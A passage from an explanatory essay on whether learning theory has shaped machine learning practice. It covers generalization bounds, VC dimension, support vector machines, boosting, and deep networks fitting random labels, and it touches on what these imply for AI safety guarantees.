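# Has learning theory changed machine learning practice, and what does that imply for AI safety?

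## What does learning theory prove, and what counts as changing practice?

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. A spam filter, for example, starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the formula sorts a set of labelled messages correctly. The filter's purpose is to sort new messages that nobody has labelled yet. Learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on the training examples carries over to new ones, and how many examples that takes.

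Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the statistical foundations of learning theory around 1970, and Leslie Valiant added a version from computer science in 1984. Practitioners still disagree about whether any of it helps them build anything. The disagreement now matters for AI safety because, if the theory can cover modern systems, it might one day provide safety guarantees, meaning proofs that a system's harmful behaviour stays within a limit under stated assumptions. If it can't, or if it mainly produces better training methods, money spent on it may mostly buy more capable systems.

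### The vocabulary

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. She tastes some and settles on a rule. The rule's training error is the share of those papayas it gets wrong, such as 3 out of 100. Its true error is the chance that it misjudges a fresh papaya from the market. She can't observe the true error directly, but she can estimate it by tasting a second batch that she didn't use to choose the rule. The share the rule gets wrong in that batch is the test error. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error, so if the true error is 10 per cent and the training error is 3 per cent, the gap is seven percentage points.

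The gap can be large. Suppose her rule is to repeat the recorded verdict for any papaya she has already tasted and to answer "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, but in the textbook's example half the papayas are tasty, so its true error is one half. This is overfitting, and the usual protection is to commit to a class of models before looking at the data. She might allow herself only rules that call a papaya tasty if it falls inside a particular rectangle on a chart of colour against softness. Some commitment of this sort is unavoidable, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that for every learning algorithm there is a task on which it will probably do badly, even though another algorithm would succeed.

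All of this assumes that the tasted papayas resemble the future ones. Theorists make that precise with the i.i.d. assumption: every example, past and future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Papayas picked at random from the same market satisfy it, but a basket from a single tree doesn't. An exercise in the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) shows why independence matters. If you toss a fair coin once, score the result as 0 or 1, and write that score down 10,000 times, the average of the list is still 0 or 1, although the true mean is one half. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), the machine learning researcher John Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption he makes, and concedes that his own example, predicting rain from air pressure and cloud, satisfies it only roughly. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution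 shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data.

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is Valiant's definition of success. A class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, returns a model with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for any ε and δ above zero and for any distribution on which some model in the class makes no mistakes. For rectangles, the algorithm draws the smallest one that encloses every tasty papaya in the sample, and 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples are enough. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, that comes to 351 papayas. An "agnostic" version drops the assumption that the class contains a perfect model and requires only that the returned model's error be within ε of the lowest error in the class.

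Proofs of such results usually rely on uniform convergence, which means that the training errors of all the models in the class are close to their true errors at the same time. If every rectangle's training error is within two percentage points of its true error, then the rectangle with the lowest training error has a true error at most four points higher than that of the best rectangle.

How many examples this takes depends on how rich the class is, and richness can't be measured by counting models when there are infinitely many. VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can label three points in a triangle in all eight ways but can't label any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for VC dimension. Huggins (2013),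 in *Learning Theory*, gives the classic counterexample of a sine wave, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class of models is on a given sample. It is computed by replacing the labels with coin flips and averaging how well the best model in the class matches them. A class that can fit any pattern of flips scores 1, the maximum, while a single fixed model scores 0. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), which sets out the theory for a computer proof checker, notes that Rademacher complexity adapts to the sample, whereas VC bounds typically ignore the data and cover the worst case. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) states that Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number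 of examples. A class with finite VC dimension therefore loses its ability to fit random labels as the sample grows.

### One formula, two answers

The simplest bound covers a finite class H. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every model in H has a generalization gap of at most

√( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where |H| is the number of models in the class. The proof takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, deals with one model: the chance that its true error exceeds its sample error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Then comes the union bound. The chance that at least one of |H| models goes wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

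Suppose an engineer checks a single finished model on 10,000 held-out examples. These examples are now the sample. The class has one member, so ln|H| is zero, and 95 per cent confidence means δ = 0.05. The bound is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.012. If the model gets 8 per cent of the held-out examples wrong, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its true error is below about 9.2 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or inner workings.

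That figure isn't very loose either. Langford's tutorial derives the same formula by loosening an exact calculation that he calls "essentially, perfectly tight". For a classifier with 38 errors in 100 trials, the two-sided version of the formula puts the true error between 26 and 50 per cent, and the exact method puts it between 30 and 47 per cent.

A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the class is finite and the formula applies. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the "discretization trick". The logarithm of the class size is about 22.18 million, so with 50,000 training examples the bound is √(22,180,000/100,000), or about 14.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound on the gap rules out nothing, and theorists call it vacuous. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) report a network with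 1.65 million parameters that fitted all 50,000 training images perfectly and still classified between 86 and 89 per cent of new images correctly, a gap of only 0.11 to 0.14.

Both calculations are correct, but they differ in when the model was chosen. The held-out examples had no influence on the choice, so that bound only has to allow for luck on one model. Training searches the class for a model that fits the sample, so its bound has to hold for even the luckiest of 2^32,000,000 candidates. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a modest search loosens it only slightly. An engineer who compares a thousand finished models on the same 10,000 fresh examples gets a bound of 2.2 points instead of 1.2. But for networks, the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of weights. Bringing the million-weight bound down to ten points would take about 1.1 billion examples.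 With the original 50,000, the largest network with a ten-point bound has about 45 weights.

The formula also treats every model in the class alike. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this is the real fault, and that long-established bounds favouring simpler models can give informative numbers even for very large networks.

### Guarantees and predictions

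Bounds of this kind belong to classical learning theory, which concerns the performance guaranteed for any model in a class, usually in the worst case. Researchers in a newer line of work, which is more like physics, study how real networks change during training and try to predict coarse quantities, such as the final loss (the score that training is meant to lower) or the best size for each training step. Deep learning science is the wider effort, both mathematical and experimental, to explain and predict how neural networks train and behave.

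In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for this newer work, which they call "learning mechanics". They describe a shift from a mathematical study of what is possible to an empirical science that puts accurate average-case predictions ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. They are theorists arguing for their own field, so their concession that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" carries more weight. They do claim some exceptions, including methods for transferring training settings from small models to large ones.

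The two bodies of work should be judged separately. A classical bound can be true but useless, as the million-weight example shows. A prediction about training can be wrong, but engineers find that out quickly, and a correct one saves them money. For safety, the comparison partly reverses, because an accurate forecast of a model's average loss doesn't show what the model will do on the rare input that causes the damage. A worst-case bound would be much closer to what a regulator wants, if anyone could make one tight. So a success for deep learning science isn't necessarily evidence that safety guarantees are on the way.

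### Five kinds of influence

People who argue about whether theory is useful are often counting different things. Huggins defends theory partly by pointing to algorithms that came out of it. In a blog post, *Use of Learning Theory*, Langford describes sceptics who think it "only useful for getting papers published", and he grants that in many papers the algorithm clearly came first and the theory was added as decoration. Both observations can be true, so it helps to separate five things a theory may do.

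1. It may yield a method. Huggins credits theory with support vector machines and boosting, two widely used ways of building classifiers.
2. It may fix a design value. An engineer who wants a held-out test accurate to one percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence, can solve the formula above for n and learn that about 15,000 examples will do.
3. It may explain a method afterwards. That has scientific value, and it may help the next designer, but the method was already in use.
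4. It may misdirect effort, by steering people away from something that would have worked.
5. It may supply a guarantee that someone relies on. The reliance matters as much as the proof.

The essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* offers a possible example of theory misdirecting practice. In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat argued that the neural networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems in perception, and that designers would have to build in the important properties by hand. They based this on the bias-variance tradeoff, the principle that a more flexible model needs more data to constrain it. The essay calls them "completely wrong" in hindsight, but showing that their forecast misdirected effort would require separate evidence that people acted on it.

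We also need evidence that practitioners rely on a guarantee, because even a good one can go unused. By 2005 the held-out bound was simple and close to exact, yet Langford found many researchers using a cruder method that treats the errors as if they followed a bell curve. When a classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, that method gives a margin of error of zero, which no finite test can justify.

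A further test in every case is whether engineers would have adopted the practice without the theory. Take testing on fresh data. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that already warns against "testing on the training data", eleven years before Valiant defined PAC learning, so engineers evidently didn't need his definition to acquire the habit. The mathematics adds a specific number, 1.2 points, in place of a vague sense that 10,000 examples is plenty. Whether a theory was needed is never certain, but it helps to know whether it came before the practice and whether a few days of trial and error would have turned up the same setting. A theory also deserves some credit for getting people somewhere sooner.

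Langford's own view is worth including because it doesn't fit neatly into the five categories. Writing from experience as a designer of algorithms, he accepts that the most direct applications of theory can fail, because worst-case bounds tend to be loose. He still thinks theory is useful, especially in its "crudest forms", as a guide to what kind of problem one has. It can help a designer decide whether a problem calls for learning at all, or whether ordinary engineering or plain memorization would solve it with less effort. If the problem does call for learning, the next step is to identify its type, such as one where the system needs to explore or where some mistakes are worse than others. The designer also has to choose an algorithm that suits the amount of data available, and Langford thinks theory can help here by putting numbers on words like "many" and "few".

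This is one practitioner's testimony, and it is hard to check because this kind of influence leaves no theorem in the finished product, and a sensible engineer might ask the same questions without having read any theory. Deciding whether a problem calls for learning, and of what type, is still sound practice, but some of the advice is dated. Langford also observed that the most scalable algorithms for very large datasets "so far" used linear models, while practitioners now use deep networks for the largest datasets.

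## Did theory shape machine learning before deep learning?

Support vector machines and boosting, the two methods that Huggins credits to theory, were among the most accurate classifiers before deep learning took over. They are the best evidence that learning theory has changed practice. They also flourished while most machine learning researchers were giving up on neural networks, and at least one prominent researcher who worked through that period blames theory for turning them away.

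### The widest margin

If a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) separates two classes of training examples without error, many slightly different boundaries usually will too, and some of them will classify new examples poorly. In the 1960s Vapnik proposed choosing the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary by themselves, so deleting any other example doesn't change it.

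The argument for this choice rests on capacity, Vapnik's term for the richness of a class of models, which VC dimension measures. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) starts from a bound in which the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with VC dimension. A richer class of models lowers the training error but raises the other term. Vapnik's "structural risk minimization" minimizes the sum, and his earlier paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* had already reported that it improved zip-code recognition.

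The VC dimension of hyperplanes through a fixed point equals the number of inputs, which is a problem if there are a billion inputs. But requiring a wide margin between the hyperplane and the examples keeps the VC dimension low. In Vapnik's theory, if every example lies within distance R of the origin and at least ρ from the hyperplane, the VC dimension is at most about R²/ρ² + 1, however many inputs there are. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that's 101.

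This argument had a gap, because a VC bound holds only if the designer fixes the class before seeing the data, and the width of the margin is known only after training. John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett and colleagues closed the gap in 1998, when people were already using the method.

A flat boundary is too crude for most problems, and the remedy is to add products of the inputs as extra inputs. A flat boundary in the enlarged space is a curved one in the original. The trouble is the size of that space: for images of 256 pixels, Cortes and Vapnik put it at about a billion dimensions once the products have up to four factors. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, got round this with what people now call the kernel trick. Finding the widest margin requires only the dot product of each pair of examples (multiply matching inputs and add up),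 and a shortcut gives the dot product in the big space without going there. Take two examples with two inputs each, x and z. Squaring their ordinary dot product gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

which is exactly the dot product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same three products for z. For 256 pixels and four factors, the computer does 256 multiplications and raises the result to the fourth power. The function that replaces the dot product is the kernel. Cortes and Vapnik then added a "soft margin" for data that no boundary separates perfectly, with a penalty, C, that sets how heavily training mistakes count against a wide margin.

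The support vector machine worked in practice. On 16-by-16 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, Cortes and Vapnik's classifiers that used products of two or more pixel values got between 4.2 and 4.7 per cent wrong. The best two-layer neural network got 6.6 per cent wrong, and LeNet1, a five-layer network that Yann LeCun's group had designed for digits, got 5.1 per cent wrong. On a larger collection with 60,000 training images, the support vector machine's error was 1.1 per cent, the same as that of the newer LeNet4. The support vector machine had no knowledge of images built into it, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed its error.

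### What the bounds did for users

Support vector machines came with a second guarantee, which has a short proof. If a training example that isn't a support vector is removed and the classifier is retrained, the boundary doesn't move, so the new classifier still gets that example right. When each example is left out and tested in turn, the share of errors therefore can't exceed the number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. Averaged over possible training sets, that ratio is an upper bound on the expected error on new data, and the bound doesn't include the number of dimensions.

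On the postal data, products of up to seven pixels give a space of around 10¹⁶ dimensions, yet each classifier had on average only 190 support vectors out of 7,300 examples, or 2.6 per cent. Cortes and Vapnik found that across all their experiments on these data, the ratio never exceeded 3 per cent for a single classifier, and the actual test error never exceeded 1.5 per cent. Each classifier separates one digit from the other nine, so always answering "no" would give an error of only about 10 per cent. A cap of 3 per cent is still informative, unlike the 1,490 per cent for the million-weight network.

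The bound is looser on the bigger dataset. The classifier for the digit nine had 2,765 support vectors among 60,000 training examples, which gives a bound of 4.6 per cent, but it made 63 errors in 10,000 tests, or 0.63 per cent. The bound is also not strictly a guarantee for any one classifier, because the theorem concerns an average over training sets. Cortes and Vapnik call it "remarkable" that the bound held every time when they used the count from a single training set.

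People who used support vector machines mostly ignored this theory. Hsu, Chang and Lin wrote *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification* (2003) for users of their popular software, and it tells beginners that they don't need to understand the theory. The user has to choose the penalty C and a number γ that controls how far each example's influence reaches. Theory explains why there is a trade-off but doesn't identify the best values. The guide recommends trying every combination on a grid, for example 11 values of C and 10 of γ, and keeping the pair with the best cross-validation score. Cross-validation means splitting the training data into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part has served as the test. With five parts, that grid takes 550 training runs.

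In the worked examples in "A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification", rescaling the inputs to a common range raised accuracy on a physics dataset from 66.9 to 96.2 per cent, and a grid search over the model's settings then added 0.7 points. On a biological dataset, the grid search raised accuracy from 78.5 to 85.2 per cent. The kernel the guide suggests trying first corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, so judging capacity by the number of dimensions would have ruled it out.

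Researchers tried to replace those 550 runs with a bound. Duan, Keerthi and Poo (2001), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Simple Performance Measures for Tuning SVM Hyperparameters*, tested several quantities that are quick to compute, and for the standard soft-margin machine none did as well as cross-validation. *Empirical comparison of cross-validation and internal metrics for tuning SVM hyperparameters* compared five measures computed on the training set with five-fold cross-validation, and cross-validation again led to better accuracy on new data. A measure of the distance between the two classes came second and was the quickest to compute. *Research Styles in Machine Learning*, on a learning theory blog, lists margin bounds for support vector machines among the bounds that "almost work" as training methods in their own right. By 2017, the question was which kind of resampling to use, and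 *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters* compared 15 ways of splitting the data on 121 datasets.

Theory supplied a method here, but no design values and no guarantee that users relied on. It is also less clear than it seems how much of the method came from theory. The statistician Leo Breiman, who had little liking for theory for its own sake, nonetheless credits Vapnik's bounds with having "led to support vector machines" in Breiman (2001), published in *Statistical Modeling*. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, gives a more complicated account. She had come to wide margins through two physicists, Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth, who published their own optimal margin algorithm. At Bell Labs she shared an office with Vapnik, who was promoting the algorithm he had invented in the 1960s, and they had heated discussions. Her husband, Bernhard Boser,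 decided to program Vapnik's version in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. Vapnik suggested adding products of features, while Guyon proposed using kernels instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the idea came from a rival team at his old institute in Moscow, but Boser tried it anyway.

Vapnik's separator is also a few years older than the VC bounds, so the bounds can't have produced it, and the physicists arrived at something similar without them. But the capacity argument did give people a reason to expect a linear classifier to generalize in a billion dimensions. Anyone who judged a model by counting its parameters would have had little reason to try one that large.

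### Boosting

Boosting came more directly from theory. PAC learning requires an algorithm that can reach any desired accuracy, given enough examples. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered a much weaker requirement, called weak learning, where the algorithm only has to do slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution of examples. They asked whether every problem that can be weakly learned can also be learned to any desired accuracy.

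In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Schapire proved that a weak learner can be turned into a strong one. His method trains the weak learner first on ordinary examples, then on a mixture chosen so that the first classifier is right exactly half the time, and finally on examples where the first two classifiers disagree. The three classifiers then decide by majority vote. If each has error β, the vote has error at most 3β² − 2β³, so an error of 40 per cent falls to at most 35.2 per cent. Repeating the construction with this three-part learner in place of the original lowers the bound to about 28.4 per cent, then 19.7 per cent, and further repetitions can bring it as close to zero as required.

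That is a proof more than a tool. Three levels of it already take 27 classifiers, and each level has to filter its own stream of examples. Yoav Freund and Schapire's AdaBoost, which *Explaining AdaBoost* describes as the first practical boosting algorithm, replaced the nested votes with a single running list of weights. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, sets it out in a few lines, which amount to this:

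1. Give each of the m training examples the weight 1/m.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples, and let ε be the total weight of those it gets wrong.
3. Give the resulting classifier a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by e^α and of each example it got right by e^(−α), then rescale so that the weights add up to one.
5. Go back to step 2, for T rounds in all. The final classifier is the weighted vote.

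If a classifier has 40 per cent error, its vote is about 0.2. After rescaling, each example it got wrong has 1.25 times its old weight, and each one it got right has five-sixths of its old weight. The two groups now have equal total weight, so that classifier is no better than chance on the reweighted examples, and the next one has to be different.

The guarantee for the training error follows from the rescaling. In each round, the weights add up to 2√(ε(1 − ε)) before rescaling, which is less than one whenever the weak learner beats chance. Call the product of these totals over all rounds P. An example that the final vote gets wrong must end with a weight of at least 1/(mP). Since the weights add up to one, at most mP examples can be in that position, so the training error is at most P. Write ε as ½ − γ, where γ is the learner's edge over guessing, and a little algebra, which Boyd-Graber,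 in *Boosting*, lays out line by line, gives

training error ≤ e^(−2γ²T)

With 1,000 training examples, the smallest possible error above zero is one in a thousand, so the fit must be perfect once the bound falls below that. If the weak learners have 40 per cent error, so γ = 0.1, this happens when T exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02, or within 346 rounds. With a million examples, it would take only 691 rounds. An engineer can also check the assumption during training by looking at ε in each round.

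Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost in 2001 to build a face detector that ran at 15 frames a second on an ordinary computer. Each weak learner compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a small window of the image and applied a threshold. AdaBoost selected a few useful features from more than 180,000 of these comparisons. The features it picked early had error rates between 10 and 30 per cent and later ones between 40 and 50, so an edge of 0.1 is fairly typical of the middle of a run. Viola and Jones then arranged the classifiers in a cascade, in which a classifier with two features rejects most windows and passes the rest to larger classifiers. They lowered the thresholds so that the classifiers would reject very few faces. AdaBoost's bound covers the plain weighted vote, so it did not apply to the finished detector.

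Boosting also influenced later methods through statistics. Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed around 2000 that AdaBoost in effect builds a sum of simple functions, adding one term at a time to reduce a particular loss. Friedman extended this to other losses with gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree fits the change in the current predictions that would reduce the loss fastest. For squared error, that is the error left by the previous trees. XGBoost, from 2016, is a widely used implementation. Its designers didn't need the weak learning theorem, but AdaBoost, the algorithm Friedman and his colleagues had reinterpreted, came from people trying to answer Kearns and Valiant's question.

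Breiman's random forests suggest that researchers would have discovered at least the voting part of boosting without theory. He grew a hundred or so decision trees on the same data, with some random choices in each, and let them vote. The error on postal digits fell from 17.1 per cent for a single tree to 6.2 per cent, and on a dataset of printed letters from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent. No theorem prompted this, and Breiman advised pursuing accuracy first and working out the reasons later. But boosting also reweights the examples so that the last classifier does no better than chance on them. That is an odd thing to do unless you are trying to turn a weak learner into a strong one, so boosting is probably the best example of a theoretical question producing a practical method.

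### Why boosting doesn't overfit

The bound above applies to training error, and the theorists' first attempt to bound error on new data went badly. A vote among more classifiers can fit more patterns. By the formula in Boyd-Graber's slides, if the weak learners have VC dimension 2, a vote after 346 rounds can have a VC dimension of up to about 20,600, which is far too high for a useful bound with 1,000 examples. By this analysis, test error should eventually rise with more rounds.

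In many experiments, boosting didn't overfit as more rounds were added. On the letters data, boosted decision trees fitted the training set perfectly after five rounds, with 8.4 per cent test error. After a thousand rounds, the test error was 3.1 per cent.

In 1998, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee offered an explanation using the borrowed idea of a margin. An example's margin here is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the wrong one. AdaBoost keeps widening margins after the training error has reached zero. They proved a bound that depends on how many training examples have small margins, the total number of examples and the complexity of the weak learners, but not on the number of rounds.

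Breiman tested this by designing arc-gv, an algorithm that maximizes the smallest margin. If large margins are what matters, arc-gv should do better than AdaBoost. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was higher.

A good answer came only in 2006, when Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They got Breiman's result, but also found that arc-gv's trees were much deeper than AdaBoost's. Breiman had tried to hold complexity fixed by giving every tree the same number of leaves, but deeper trees are more complex even when the number of leaves is equal. The bound depends on complexity as well as on margins, so the comparison wasn't fair. When they switched to decision stumps, which have a single split and therefore all have the same depth, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had better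 margins over most of the examples and lower test error.

That answers Breiman's counterexample but makes the theory harder to refute, since one now has to say which feature of the whole spread of margins matters. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a candidate in 2011, with a sharper bound than one based on the minimum margin, and found that AdaBoost usually did better on it than a rival algorithm that maximizes the minimum margin. But researchers have since improved the whole spread of an ensemble's margins with complexity held fixed and seen no gain on test data. Margins are probably part of the explanation. Breiman headed one section of a 2000 paper on ensembles of decision trees "My kingdom for some good theory." People went on using AdaBoost throughout the debate.

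### When time runs out before data

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007) is a smaller contribution than either of these, but it was aimed directly at practice. Classical theory compares the model with the lowest training error to the best model in its class, and takes for granted that the computer can find the former. Bottou and Bousquet split a trained model's excess error, over and above the best possible predictor, into three parts:

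- approximation error, because the best model in the class may not be good enough;
- estimation error, because a finite sample may point to the wrong member of the class;
- optimization error, because the training algorithm stops before it reaches the minimum.

If examples are scarce, it makes sense to reduce the optimization error to zero, since there is enough computing time to do so. But when examples are plentiful and time is short, that time is better spent on processing more data than on fitting one batch precisely.

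This strongly affects the choice of algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent processes every example before taking a step, and the number of steps it needs grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. Stochastic gradient descent takes a step after each example or small batch, but the number of steps grows in proportion to the precision. Suppose there are a million examples and the target is within 0.001 of the minimum. Ignoring constants, gradient descent takes about 7 steps and processes 7 million examples, counting repeats, while stochastic gradient descent processes 1,000. For a target of one in a billion, gradient descent processes 21 million and stochastic gradient descent a billion, so gradient descent needs less computation. But if the estimation error is itself around 0.001, the extra precision is of no practical use. The omitted constants can favour gradient descent, though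 they don't grow with the size of the dataset.

Stochastic gradient descent dates from 1951, and neural network researchers were using it in the 1980s, so the analysis explained a method already in use. It answered the objection that the method is a poor optimizer by showing that a poor optimizer can be the better learning algorithm. Users also had a practical need for faster methods. In a later edition of their guide, Hsu and colleagues report that their standard support vector software took 346 seconds to cross-validate on 20,242 news documents, while software for linear models without kernels took 3 seconds and was slightly more accurate. The analysis assumed a convex problem, one with a single valley, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy.

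### The years without neural networks

The charge that theory did harm centres on convexity. A neural network's loss is not convex. It has many valleys, so there was no proof that training would find a good one, and researchers moved to methods with proofs. In 2017 Ali Rahimi told the main machine learning conference that the field had become alchemy. LeCun replied, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, that the same attitude had once led researchers "to abandon neural nets for over 10 years", despite ample evidence that they worked. He compares those researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under the street light. In Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, he adds that bad valleys turned out to be rare, and that experiments, not theorems, changed people's minds.

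If he is right, this is the clearest case of theory misdirecting effort. But he is blaming a demand for convergence proofs, which belongs to optimization theory. A separate worry, that networks had too many weights to generalize, came from learning theory. Boser and colleagues open their 1992 paper by saying that classifiers with many adjustable parameters will probably fit the training set and then do poorly on new data. They cite the pessimistic article by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat. So at least some people who changed the field's direction had read that forecast and shared its reasoning, although Boser was building special hardware for neural networks at the time.

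Theorists didn't all agree that the number of weights was what mattered. In 1998 Bartlett published a bound for two-layer networks in which the size of the weights replaces their number. If the weights going into each unit add up to at most A in absolute value, the error on new data is at most a measure of the fit to the training set plus roughly

A³ √( ln(n)/m )

where n is the number of inputs and m the number of examples. The number of hidden units is absent. For the postal digits (n = 256, m = 7,300) and A = 2, the second term is about 0.22. For A = 10 it is about 28, which is vacuous. So the bound was no use for certifying a real network, but it did show that counting weights was the wrong way to condemn one, and it gave some support to habits that keep weights small, such as stopping training early.

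In a 1995 essay, written after refereeing papers for that same conference, Breiman complained about the growing emphasis on mathematical theory, which he thought wasn't critical to the development of machine learning. He also listed questions he wanted theory to answer, including why networks with a great many parameters don't overfit, how many effective parameters they have, and why training doesn't head for a poor local minimum. Six years later he credited theory with a major advance in support vector machines, so he was less hostile to it than the essay suggests. More than two decades after the essay, a technical perspective in Communications of the ACM still reported no conclusive idea of why such networks don't overfit.

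Two bets from the same year show what insiders expected. Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs group where Vapnik, Guyon and LeCun worked, bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks did well on large datasets, meaning that they would have clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but stipulated that he would still win if he worked it out himself. He then bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind. Jackel lost the first bet. Bartlett's theorem arrived before the deadline, but a bound of 28 on an error rate is useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1. Vapnik lost the second because people had never stopped using neural networks for applications such as detecting credit card fraud.

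Vapnik remained critical of deep learning. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), he suggested that many deep learning practitioners are good engineers who don't truly know what they are doing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Vladimir Vapnik* episode, he called deep learning a product of imagination and irrelevant to the problem. He also criticized his own field in that episode, calling textbook theory a "science about nothing" because it takes the class of models as given, when the hardest part is finding a small class that contains a good model. People who design network architectures would say they are looking for such a class.

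Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, explains the lost years differently. He thinks computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Researchers also started training with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. Support vector machines meanwhile worked well, needed less expertise and gave repeatable results, so on this account their more sophisticated theory was only a bonus.

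Hinton's account fits the record better. At recognising digits, Cortes and Vapnik's best support vector machine did about as well as the best network they compared it with, so a practitioner in 1995 could choose whichever was easier to use without caring about proofs. Networks then won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, once there were enough labelled pictures and fast enough processors, and no new theorem made this possible. But LeCun was there, and his account is more about researchers than users. Academics who want publishable proofs may well have avoided a method that offered none, and if more of them had worked on networks, someone might have found a good way to set the starting weights sooner. This can explain only part of the delay, though, because even with many more researchers, the field couldn't have trained the 2012 network on the computers of 1995.

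## Why did generalization bounds fail for deep networks, and did engineers need them?

By 2012, neural networks with far more weights than training images were winning contests, and theorists set out to explain why they didn't overfit. They usually tried to find some sense in which trained networks are simple and derive a generalization bound from it. In the retrospective *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong blogger who entered the field in early 2016 recalls "cautious optimism" that this would work. The title refers to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image classifiers on random labels.

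### Fitting noise

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on it, with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. Two were small versions of well-known image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two were plain multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They also trained a full-size Inception network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They damaged the data in several ways:

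- giving each image a random class with some probability, so that only part of the labels were wrong;
- replacing every label with a random one;
- shuffling the pixels, with the same rearrangement for every image;
- shuffling the pixels differently in each image;
- replacing the pixels with random noise.

On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the networks reached between 99.3 and 100 per cent training accuracy, but their test accuracy was about 10 per cent, which is chance. The training settings didn't need adjusting, and according to the retrospective, convergence took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On ImageNet, the network learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels. When only some labels were wrong, test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, so the networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorizing the rest.

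A short proof in the paper shows that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to give n images with d pixel values any set of labels. The first d weights turn each image into a single number. The designer sorts the images by that number and sets one hidden unit's threshold just below each image's number. The lowest image then switches on one unit, the next switches on two, and so on, so the designer can choose the output weights one at a time to give each image its label. For CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues cropped it, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find such weights, so the experiments were still needed.

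Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularization, meaning any device that discourages a close fit to the training data, explained why these networks generalized when trained on real labels. They tried weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training; dropout, which switches off random units; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops. The small Inception network classified 89.05 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with cropping and weight decay, and 85.75 per cent with neither. A perceptron of about the same size classified 52.39 per cent correctly with neither, so the choice of architecture made about ten times as much difference as regularization.

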